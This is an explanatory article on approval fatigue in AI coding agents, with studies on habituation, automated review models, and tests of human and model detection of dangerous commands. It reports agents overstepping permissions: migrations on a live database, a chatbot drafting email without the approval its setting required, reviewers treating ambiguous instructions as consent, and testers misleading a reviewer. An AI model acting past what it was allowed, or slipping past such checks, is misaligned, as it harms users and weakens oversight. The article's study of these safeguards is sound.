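# Approval fatigue in AI agents and whether clicking a permission prompt is informed consent

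## What is an approval prompt, and what is the click supposed to do?

An approval prompt is a dialog in which an AI agent asks a user to allow or deny an action before it runs. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user, such as editing files, running commands, sending email or spending money. A wrong action can do damage that a wrong chat reply cannot, so makers of agents often require a person's approval first, usually given by clicking "Yes" or "Allow".

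Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. It also warns of approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows many such prompts. This raises the questions of whether the click is informed consent and whether it moves responsibility for any harm from the agent's maker to the user. Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily and with an understanding of what they are permitting. The answers to both questions depend on what mechanically happens around the click.

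### From proposal to pause

A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives its input, such as a terminal command. An ordinary program outside the model reads the call and either runs it or doesn't. Claude Code first checks the call against the user's saved rules, starting with rules that forbid calls, then rules that require asking the user, then rules that allow calls. The first matching rule applies. Some harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, run without a prompt.

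If nothing has already decided whether the call may run, the program holds it and shows the prompt. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, execution stays paused until an answer comes back, however long that takes. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a similar process in the company's toolkit for building agents, where a run stops, hands the pending request to the application, and later resumes from its saved state.

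Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows a typical prompt. It has a title ("Bash command", after the program that interprets typed commands), a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`), and the question of whether to proceed, with the possible answers listed below.

"Yes" allows the action once. On most prompts the user can add a comment to "Yes", but Claude Code runs the action before passing the comment to the model. Typing "yes, but only on the test copy" therefore doesn't restrict that action.

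"Yes, and don't ask again" creates a standing permission, a rule that approves later actions of the same kind without asking. For a command, Claude Code saves the rule in the project's settings, so it also applies in future sessions, whereas permission to edit files lapses when the session ends. The rule matches the text of a command, with an asterisk standing for any text, and commands that match the same rule can have very different effects. The documentation gives the example of a rule that permits `devbox run` followed by anything. Because `devbox run` executes whatever comes after it, the rule also permits `devbox run` followed by a command to delete files. Anthropic limits the danger somewhat by having Claude Code offer "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow.

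Choosing "No" blocks the action. If the user adds a reason, the agent receives it and continues with a different approach. Without a reason, Claude Code normally stops and waits.

### The sixty-first command

In an invented example, Ines runs a bicycle workshop and has built its booking system herself, though she is not a programmer by trade. She asks an agent to repair the system's automated tests, and it asks for her approval before running each command. She approves sixty commands, such as running a test, installing a component or creating a folder, and each does what it appears to do.

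The sixty-first prompt shows the command `npm run setup` and the description "Prepare the test data". The command runs a script, stored in another file, that empties a database and refills it with dummy entries. Because of an old line in a settings file, that database is the live one. Ines clicks "Yes" and loses four months of her own work, along with the orders and contact details of the workshop's customers. There is no recent backup. The agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy. No attacker was involved, and the prompt displayed exactly the command that ran.

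The case is realistic. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes an agent that attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic also lists this kind of honest mistake, in which an agent believes a shared resource exists only for testing, among the reasons agents do dangerous things.

### Ways around the prompt

By 2026 the main programming agents offered several ways to avoid answering sixty prompts in an afternoon. The simplest is a standing permission, and some people make it very broad. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) looked at how staff at OpenAI used Codex, the company's programming agent. A sizable minority had permitted every command that begins with `python`, which allows almost anything because Python is a general programming language. They also found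 a settings file that always allowed the agent to launch another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

A bypass mode turns the prompts off. Codex's short name for this setting is `--yolo`. Claude Code's equivalent still prompts for a few actions, but Anthropic tells users to use it only on isolated machines where the agent can't cause damage.

A sandbox instead limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach, and the operating system enforces those limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the usual arrangement for Codex, in which the agent works freely inside the project folder with no network access and asks only when it needs to go further. This would probably have helped Ines. If her live database was on another machine, the script could not have reached it, and the agent would have had to ask for network access, a strange request when preparing test data.

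In the newest arrangement, automated review, a model decides instead of the user whether an agent's action may run. OpenAI's version handles only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713. The agent found a safer path after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. Automated review is optional in Codex, and OpenAI's documentation still lists the user as the default reviewer.

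Anthropic introduced automated review in *Auto mode for Claude Code* as a research preview that developers had to switch on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, auto mode is the default in recent versions for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. New users there will see routine approval prompts only if they choose them, or after the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total.

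Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The model let through 17%, a rough figure because it represents only about nine actions. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic describes the model as finding "approval-shaped evidence" and failing to check whether it amounted to consent for the action's full effect. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step down for anyone who reads every prompt.

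Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and advise against treating it as a guarantee.

It is hard to say whether auto mode would have saved Ines's database. Its list of actions to block includes migrations on live systems. But when Claude Code sends the review request itself, it leaves out the contents of files the agent has read, to keep hostile text in them from influencing the reviewing model. If the setup script was already in the project, the reviewing model might have had little more information than Ines had.

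### Frequent questions or opaque answers

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) offer the broadest comparison of these arrangements. They reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, most of them academic papers, and then tested five commercial products from two companies: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (an agent for desktop work), ChatGPT in chat mode, ChatGPT in agent mode, and Codex. For each one, they opened a new account, granted access to a test mailbox or folder where possible, gave the product tasks under every available setting, and then tried to withdraw the access.

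Twelve of the 21 research proposals are designed to spare users the work of specifying permissions, and only three rely on the user to judge actions as they come up. By contrast, four of the five companies' products relied on the user to do this at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required. Michael and Roesner conclude that products tend towards one of two extremes, either constant prompts or automated decisions that users can barely see or control.

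Their most troubling finding is that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the permission was set to "Needs approval" rather than "Always allow" or "Blocked". The browser's log showed that the software had marked the request as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. When they asked Claude about it, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the mechanism. An unsent draft harms nobody, and a person who asks for a draft has arguably agreed to one. Still, a user who has chosen "Needs approval" will assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears, and the only way to rule out these silent approvals was to disable the tool.

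Claude Cowork had a similar gap. Once a user had let it delete files in a folder, they could not withdraw that permission from the session, and the permission took effect again if anyone reopened the session. Codex did better, with a visible switch for automated review, but the switch covered every tool in a session at once.

Michael and Roesner studied a small sample of closed products, which they could observe only from the outside and which the companies change often. Their evidence supports the limited conclusion that users cannot tell from a prompt on the screen which actions will produce one. Michael and Roesner describe this as the appearance of control alongside a reduction in actual control.

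### Four jobs for one click

People who defend approval prompts, or complain about them, often have different purposes in mind. There are at least four.

The prompt may be meant to tell the user what is about to happen. It may also be meant to stop a bad action by giving someone the chance to refuse. The click may authorise the agent to act, and it may leave a record that a person agreed.

The Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools, covers the first three. Its section on tools says that a human should always be able to deny a tool call. Its general principles go further and say that users must "explicitly consent to and understand" all operations, and that applications must obtain consent before using any tool. These consent requirements are not formally binding, however, because the standard gives words like "must" binding force only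 in capital letters, and the sentences about consent use lower case. The standard also says that the protocol cannot enforce them.

Companies rely on logs for the fourth job. Claude Code can log each permission decision. According to Anthropic, each entry includes the tool's name, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and whether it came from a saved rule or from the user. Codex can produce a similar log, but it is off by default. Neither description includes a field for what the user understood.

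Ines's click did some of the four jobs much better than others. It did not inform her, because there was nothing on the screen about a live database. She had a real chance to stop the command, since the software waited for her, but she had no reason to use it. The click fully authorised the command as far as the software was concerned. It did best at creating a record, which is also the job most likely to matter in a dispute. Any log would show that the user accepted the command, and the entry would be identical to one left by an expert who had read the script line by line.

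An approval prompt can serve one purpose and fail at another. A cautious user who refuses every unfamiliar command may prevent a disaster without understanding anything. A standing permission authorises actions that nobody will look at. If logging is off, a careful, well-informed approval may leave no record.

Philosophy and law have more exact terms for what a click might accomplish. Consent is permission that makes it acceptable for someone to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. Ines could perhaps give it for her own work, but her customers did not click anything. Authorisation gives another party the power or permission to act on one's behalf, and it can be narrower than the power the software grants. Assent is outward agreement to terms, which contract law can treat as binding even if the person did not read them.

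Two more terms concern who pays for harm. Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person or company would take to avoid foreseeable harm. Someone could accuse Ines of negligence for clicking, or the agent's maker for showing her so little. Comparative fault reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the fault, so if a court found Ines a quarter to blame, it would cut her compensation by a quarter.

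## Do people read a warning they have seen many times?

Ines clicked "Yes" to sixty harmless commands before the one that emptied her database. Psychologists would expect her to look less closely at the sixty-first prompt than at the first because of habituation, the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Researchers have repeatedly found habituation in experiments with security warnings on computers and phones, although people do heed some kinds of warning most of the time.

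### How habituation works

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) explains the process with a theory from 1970, in which the brain forms a mental model of a warning when a person first sees it. When another warning appears, the brain unconsciously compares it with the model. If the two match, the brain responds less, and the person relies on the model instead of looking properly at the warning. If they don't match, attention recovers. Some attention also returns if the person doesn't see the warning for a while, because the model fades.

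People don't decide to habituate to a warning. Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, including single-celled ones, and it lets an animal ignore things that don't matter. Vance and colleagues distinguish it from habit, which is a learned action such as moving the pointer to "Yes" as soon as a box appears. Habituation affects attention, whether or not any action follows. Someone who uses an agent every day may well have both habituated to its prompts and formed a habit of approving them.

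A careless click can have causes other than repetition. A tired person pays less attention to everything, including things they have never seen before. Reading more closely wouldn't help someone who never understood the warning. Someone else may have reasonably decided that reading isn't worth the time. The term "approval fatigue" covers all of these, which is a problem because rest might help the tired person but wouldn't help the confused one.

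### Five days in a scanner

Most of the direct evidence on warnings comes from one group of researchers, centred on Brigham Young University. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for brain activity. In *Users Aren't (Necessarily) Lazy* (2014), Anderson, Vance and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas fell sharply as people saw the same images again. The drop was larger for security warnings than for ordinary software screens. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop after only the second exposure.

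A single session cannot show whether a night's rest undoes the effect, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 young adults and tracked their eye movements at the same time of day for five days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each and rated how severe they were. Twenty security warnings appeared four times a day and always looked the same. Another twenty appeared as often but looked different each time, with changes such as a red background, an added symbol, or an animation that made the box jiggle or grow. The rest were ordinary software screens, including twenty new ones each day. The new screens were a check for tiredness, since a tired person should respond less to those as well.

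The average number of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) fell from 9.1 per warning on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. It recovered only slightly overnight, by roughly 0.4 of a fixation, and the scans showed no significant recovery on the last day. Warnings whose appearance changed held attention better, both within a day and across the week.

These changes are modest. On the fifth day, people still looked at each warning for about two of the three seconds, though they were lying in a scanner with nothing else to look at. Less attention also doesn't necessarily lead to a worse decision. Vance and colleagues acknowledge that someone may recognise a warning at a glance and still respond correctly.

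### Three weeks in an app store

To measure decisions, the same researchers built an app store and recruited students to review its apps. Each weekday for three weeks, the students had to choose three apps out of ten, install them on their own phones and rank them. Before each installation, the store displayed the app's permissions. The researchers told students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time or selling their browsing data. Students had to pass a quiz on this list before starting. They believed that the store was independent and that its apps might be dangerous, but the researchers had checked that the apps were safe.

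The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The warning always looked the same for 55 of them, and its appearance varied for the other 47. Both groups refused 87% of the risky apps at first. By the end, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warning stayed the same and 76% among those whose warning varied.

In the researchers' statistical model, each warning that a student had already seen in the unchanging design cut the odds of refusing a risky app by about 2.7%. At that rate, a student who started out refusing 89% of risky apps (odds of eight to one) would refuse 61% after sixty warnings (odds of about 1.6 to one). The decline was less than half as steep with the varying design.

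Lack of understanding is a poor explanation for this result. The students knew the forbidden list, and in a final survey they still rated the risky permissions 6 out of 7 for concern, against 2 for the safe ones. Tiredness is also a poor explanation, because they saw so few warnings a day. A student who had deliberately decided that the warnings weren't worth reading would have little reason to reconsider just because the box flipped as it appeared, although an animation may also make a box slower to dismiss.

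Other explanations are harder to rule out. No student came to harm by installing a forbidden app, so some may have concluded that the store's warnings were false alarms, as Vance and colleagues concede. Refusing also meant having to pick another app, and after the first three choices, each new one had an even chance of being risky too. Some students may therefore have learned that it was quicker to install the app anyway. Ines was in a similar position, since sixty approvals had done no harm and a refusal would have delayed her repairs.

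Vance and colleagues also summarise earlier work that is closer to the situation in which she made her mistake. In a 2013 experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, people saw a dialog many times in quick succession. When its contents then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. A follow-up found that showing a dialog more often cut the proportion who noticed a change to a third.

### Lessons from other dialogs

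Habituation also carries over from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and an fMRI experiment, describes how ordinary notifications can weaken people's response to security warnings, even when they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different from notifications, or having people respond to them in a different way, reduced the problem.

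Böhme and Köpsell (2010) reported something similar in *Trained to accept*, a far larger field experiment. They showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, in twelve versions that varied features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. Users agreed less often to a polite request that left them free to refuse, contrary to what research in social psychology had suggested. They accepted more readily the more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement. To tell considered answers from automatic ones, Böhme and Köpsell looked at how long users took and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had probably taught people to accept anything in that form, and people have since had much more practice with cookie banners.

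The result is striking because users of a privacy tool should be warier than most, but it doesn't separate habituation from other causes. Buttons that make a choice look voluntary also show people that they can say no, and some may have refused because they only then understood the question.

### Permissions that few people understood

*Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, found that poor understanding was the larger problem. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions on the last page before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online, then watched and interviewed another 25 as they installed apps on their own phones.

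In each study, about 17% of people looked at the permissions. Of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person, ten didn't know that the page listed permissions, and two of those ten thought it was legal terms. Habituation can't explain why someone ignores a list they have never noticed. Another ten people knew about the list but didn't look, and habituation is a better explanation for some of them. Three of them said they used to check the list but had stopped, and one participant no longer worried about apps tracking her location because so many requested it.

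Each survey respondent also answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. To count as right, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though about half of all answers included at least one correct option. In the interviews, the researchers asked the 25 participants whether an app on their own phone could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, no better than guessing, and one of those who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps. Such questions are hard because nobody can tell what a permission excludes without knowing which other permissions exist.

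Android's wording also misled people. It listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought the permission let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls.

Even so, five of the 25 people could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the app's permissions, although two of the five understood hardly any of the permissions on their own phones. Felt and colleagues suggested that the few users who read and understood the permissions might protect everyone else by writing reviews. Reviews would not have helped Ines, because her prompt concerned a script on her own system that nobody else was going to review.

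### Warnings that people heed

The best evidence that warnings can work comes from web browsers. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from volunteers to study responses to about 25 million real warnings. Malware warnings appear for sites that may install harmful software, and phishing warnings for sites that try to trick visitors, for example into giving up a password. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't verify a site's identity. The table shows the share of warnings that users clicked past.

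| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In every case except Chrome's SSL warning, most people turned back. Earlier laboratory studies had found much higher click-through rates, partly because people behave differently in a laboratory. In one of the studies that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through.

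The gap between the two SSL figures suggests that design matters a great deal, but some of it may come from the way the browsers counted. Chrome did not let users bypass the warning on certain important sites, such as PayPal, where they would have been most likely to turn back. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. Firefox also remembered exceptions, whereas Chrome repeated its warning on every visit. Someone who avoided one faulty site but visited another nine times would see two warnings in Firefox and click past one, a rate of 50%. The same person would see ten warnings in Chrome and click past nine, a rate of 90%. The repetition may also have made Chrome users pay less attention.

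Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks explains why people bypassed Chrome's SSL warning more often than Firefox's. Chrome's SSL warning took one click to bypass and Firefox's took three. But Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to Firefox's one, and people still bypassed Chrome's more often.

Technical skill didn't make people more cautious. Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked past 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users. Linux offers no special protection against phishing, so they had no obvious reason to feel safer.

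Malware and phishing warnings have advantages over approval prompts. They are almost always right and fairly rare. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings during the roughly month-long study showed fewer than three on average. An agent can ask for more approvals than that in a few minutes, nearly all of them for harmless actions. A browser warning also urges the user to turn back, while an approval prompt asks permission for the next step of a job the user requested.

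### Rare dangers

Psychologists who study visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. A screener who finds a weapon in every second bag keeps looking carefully, but if weapons turn up in one bag in a thousand, the screener gets used to answering "nothing there", gives up each search sooner and needs stronger evidence to report a weapon.

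Unlike habituation, the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss targets more often when they are rare, can occur even when a baggage screener never sees the same bag twice. Changing the look of a prompt would therefore probably not prevent it. Removing harmless prompts might, since dangerous ones would make up a larger share of the rest.

Reading a command differs from scanning a picture, so the comparison is only suggestive. But the rates are low enough to cause concern. OpenAI's reviewing model, for example, refused only about 1% of requests, so a person doing the same job would have approved nearly all of them.

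### When reading costs more than it saves

Hardly anyone reads everything they agree to. WIK's *Personal Data and Privacy* cites research in which consumers opened about 0.05% of agreements before accepting them. It also notes that reading the terms of every website a person visits in a year would take several weeks of full-time work. Vance and colleagues accept that some people consciously decide to ignore warnings, citing Herley's 2009 paper on the "rational rejection of security advice".

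A calculation with invented figures shows how clicking without reading could make sense. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes one minute and the user's time is worth 30 euros an hour. One prompt in 1,000 would cause harm, averaging 400 euros, and careful reading catches half of the harmful prompts. Reading 1,000 prompts would take almost 17 hours, worth 500 euros, and prevent an average loss of 200 euros, so clicking without reading would be cheaper.

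In general, reading pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that a prompt is harmful, *d* is the chance that reading reveals the harm, *L* is the size of the loss and *c* is the cost of reading. With the figures above, reading starts to pay once the average loss exceeds 1,000 euros. Four months of Ines's work is probably worth more than that.

But users rarely know *p* or *L*, and their own experience is a poor guide. If one command in 20 were harmful, a run of 60 harmless ones would still happen about 5% of the time. If one in 100 were harmful, such a run would happen more often than not. Ines could therefore learn very little from her clean record about a danger that might turn up once in several hundred commands.

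The calculation also includes only the user's own losses. Ines's customers lost data too, and they got no benefit from the 50 cents she saved on each prompt. The calculation's only options are reading everything and reading nothing, but the sensible policy would be to skim most prompts and study the suspicious ones, provided that the dangerous prompts look suspicious. It also treats not reading as a choice, but someone who has habituated may have fully intended to read and not noticed that they had stopped.

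The cost of reading and the chance of catching a problem depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Suppose the maker could have every prompt state plainly what the action would do, such as "This will empty the live database". A user might then read each prompt in five seconds and catch 90% of harmful actions. Reading 1,000 prompts would cost about 42 euros in time and avert 360 euros in losses, so the same user, with the same risks, would now do better to read.

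## How do people respond to approval prompts from AI agents?

Browser warnings and app permissions are only loosely similar to an AI agent's approval prompts. Evidence on agent prompts began to appear in 2026, and much of it comes from Anthropic, which sells an agent and can count its users' clicks.

### 97% approved

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the rate had risen to 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). The company gives no reason for the rise. People may have been reading the prompts less, or the agent may have been proposing fewer bad actions.

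A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a user who catches all of them approves 99.5% of requests, while a user who catches none approves 100%. Refusals for ordinary reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach, would easily hide that difference of half a percentage point. OpenAI's reviewing model, which doesn't get bored, approved 99% of requests.

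Anthropic reports that when Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for permission prompts. This is good evidence that people engage with plans and push back when they have something they can judge. But plans are written in ordinary language and contain more to disagree with, and rejecting one may only mean wanting a different approach. The gap also doesn't show how many approved commands users should have refused, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

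### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people miss dangerous requests. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, which Anthropic presented as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. To know which request was dangerous, the researchers made one approval prompt partway through each session show a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic also measured how many of the same commands auto mode would block.

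Anthropic reports that testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and automated review stopped 937 (89%). The review alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6, so both stopped 137 and about 110 got past both.

| | Review blocked | Review allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Having both a person and the model check each command would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the model alone. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the model's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed. The shortfall suggests that those commands also tended to be harder for people to spot, which weakens the case for relying on a person to catch what the software lets through.

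A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test, and Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the model stopped. The company's earlier finding that the model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions offers some reassurance. For people, the closest baseline is the 3% of prompts that real users reject. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused the dangerous command about 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because these are different groups of people, but by that stage testers seem to have been barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than an ordinary one.

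### Most misses were not fatigue

Early in a session, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands, so the fall to 5% looks like habituation. The odds of a refusal fell to roughly a quarter of their starting level, similar to the drop in the app store built by Vance and colleagues, where sixty identical warnings cut the odds to about a fifth.

The big difference was at the start, when the students in that store refused 87% of risky apps and the testers refused only 17% of dangerous commands. The students had learned what to refuse, but nobody had told the testers what to look for. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but knowing what counts as dangerous may matter more than not yet being tired of prompts.

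Fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the missed commands. If the testers had kept catching 17% of commands, as they did early on, they would have missed about 874. They missed 910, so the decline explains roughly 36 misses, or 4%. Halving the number of prompts would reduce those 36 misses but do very little about the rest.

Professional testers may have clicked through thousands of similar dialogs before the study began, so some of the 83% who failed at the start of a session may already have been habituated. The study can't separate them from testers who read the command and didn't understand it.

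The decline might also be partly a selection effect. People who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so careless people could be overrepresented among those who reached the fiftieth. Randomly assigning the position of the dangerous prompt would largely fix this, but Anthropic doesn't mention doing so.

### Somebody else's computer

The most serious problem with the 13.6% figure is probably that the testers weren't working on their own projects. Approving a destructive command in a disposable environment does the tester no harm, while refusing it might delay a paid job, so some testers may have noticed the danger and clicked anyway. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or it could have convinced them that the organisers wouldn't let anything bad happen. Ines would presumably have been more alert to a command that visibly threatened her own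 bookings.

The gap would remain even if half of the testers who approved the command had recognised the danger and didn't care. Counting that half as successes would raise the human score to 57%, well short of 89%.

The commands were also "clearly dangerous", although Anthropic gives no examples. The one Ines approved would hardly qualify. The study is much more informative about people who overlook a visible danger than about dangers that neither a person nor a model could see in the command.

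Because each tester faced only one dangerous command, the average doesn't show whether some testers read more carefully than others. Perhaps one tester in seven reads every prompt, or perhaps every tester reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, some users are careful enough that they would be worse off letting a model decide for them. Anthropic seems to allow for this, since the article that reports the 13.6% also recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that real customers depend on). That advice would be odd if everyone reviewed as badly as the average tester.

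### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

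This avoids the artificial setting, but users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the kind of work they did. Using only flagged sessions is a worse problem, because the result depends on what triggers a flag. In a hypothetical example, manual approval and auto mode each have 10,000 sessions, 20 of which contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag all 20 harmful sessions in each mode, plus 297 harmless ones under manual approval and 813 in auto mode, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. These rates match the published figures, even though the two modes in the example are equally dangerous.

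In the manual group, a user could apparently have clicked "Yes" to an action that Anthropic still counted as something they hadn't explicitly asked for. So Anthropic didn't treat a click on a prompt as equivalent to a request when measuring harm.

All of these figures appeared in an announcement that auto mode would become the default for individual and team plans from 14 August. The company had a commercial reason to want figures that favored auto mode, because it wants people to leave its agent running for hours. In the same announcement, it advertises that auto mode users at business customers complete about 25% more sets of code changes. Willison (2026), an outside commentator, agreed in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He also pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands that the model would have let through,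 and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks.

### What developers say they do

Researchers outside the companies can't see what users click, so they have mostly asked them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

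Nearly half of respondents said they read prompts carefully, which is hard to reconcile with testers catching only one in seven dangerous commands. Part of the gap is probably due to people's tendency to describe themselves as more diligent than they are. The respondents also came from the researchers' contacts and from online communities, so they may have cared more about permissions than most users do. But people can also read a command carefully and still not know what it will do.

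The answers also suggest that people ration their attention fairly sensibly. Of the respondents, 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests. 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access. This extra scrutiny wouldn't have helped Ines, because her command was neither unexpected nor visibly destructive.

The interviews suggest why people stop paying attention to approval prompts. One practitioner had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. A third often approved requests without much thought because of a rush to deliver. That problem is different from habituation, and a redesigned prompt wouldn't fix it.

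Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Otherwise, a tool that learns from past clicks could treat a week of approvals given out of fatigue as standing permission. They also cite an experiment by Yan in which people supervising simulated agents explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

Refusing didn't always feel effective either, which gives people another reason not to do it. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee suspected that it had found a way around the refusals. It may have found a legitimate alternative, since agents are supposed to look for one, but the interviewee couldn't tell.

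### Knowing about the risk

A larger survey casts doubt on the idea that people approve carelessly because they haven't heard about the dangers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one type without close review.

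That figure sounds worse than it is, because one type of action out of seven was enough to count. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% (reading sensitive files) to 36% (using the internet or connected tools). Wu and colleagues also note that approving a familiar, low-risk action without scrutiny can be reasonable, and they treat their result as a habit rather than a mistake.

Surprisingly, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because heavy users hear more stories and also click more. Developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported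 less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who inspected diffs (displays of exactly which lines have changed) were more careful about four types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but people who already like checking things may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

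These answers were all collected at one point in time, so they can't establish that knowing about incidents makes people careless, but they make it hard to believe that another warning about the risks would be enough.

### From approving to watching

Many people solve the problem by no longer answering prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

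Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Similarly, 57% of developers told Wu and colleagues that they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. If this interpretation is right, people exercise more control than a low refusal rate suggests.

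Some of the extra interruptions may simply replace refusals. Once users turn the prompts off, they can't refuse individual actions, so interrupting is the main way left to object. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more hands-off from the start than those who gave up earlier.

People seem to interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run something risky or destructive.

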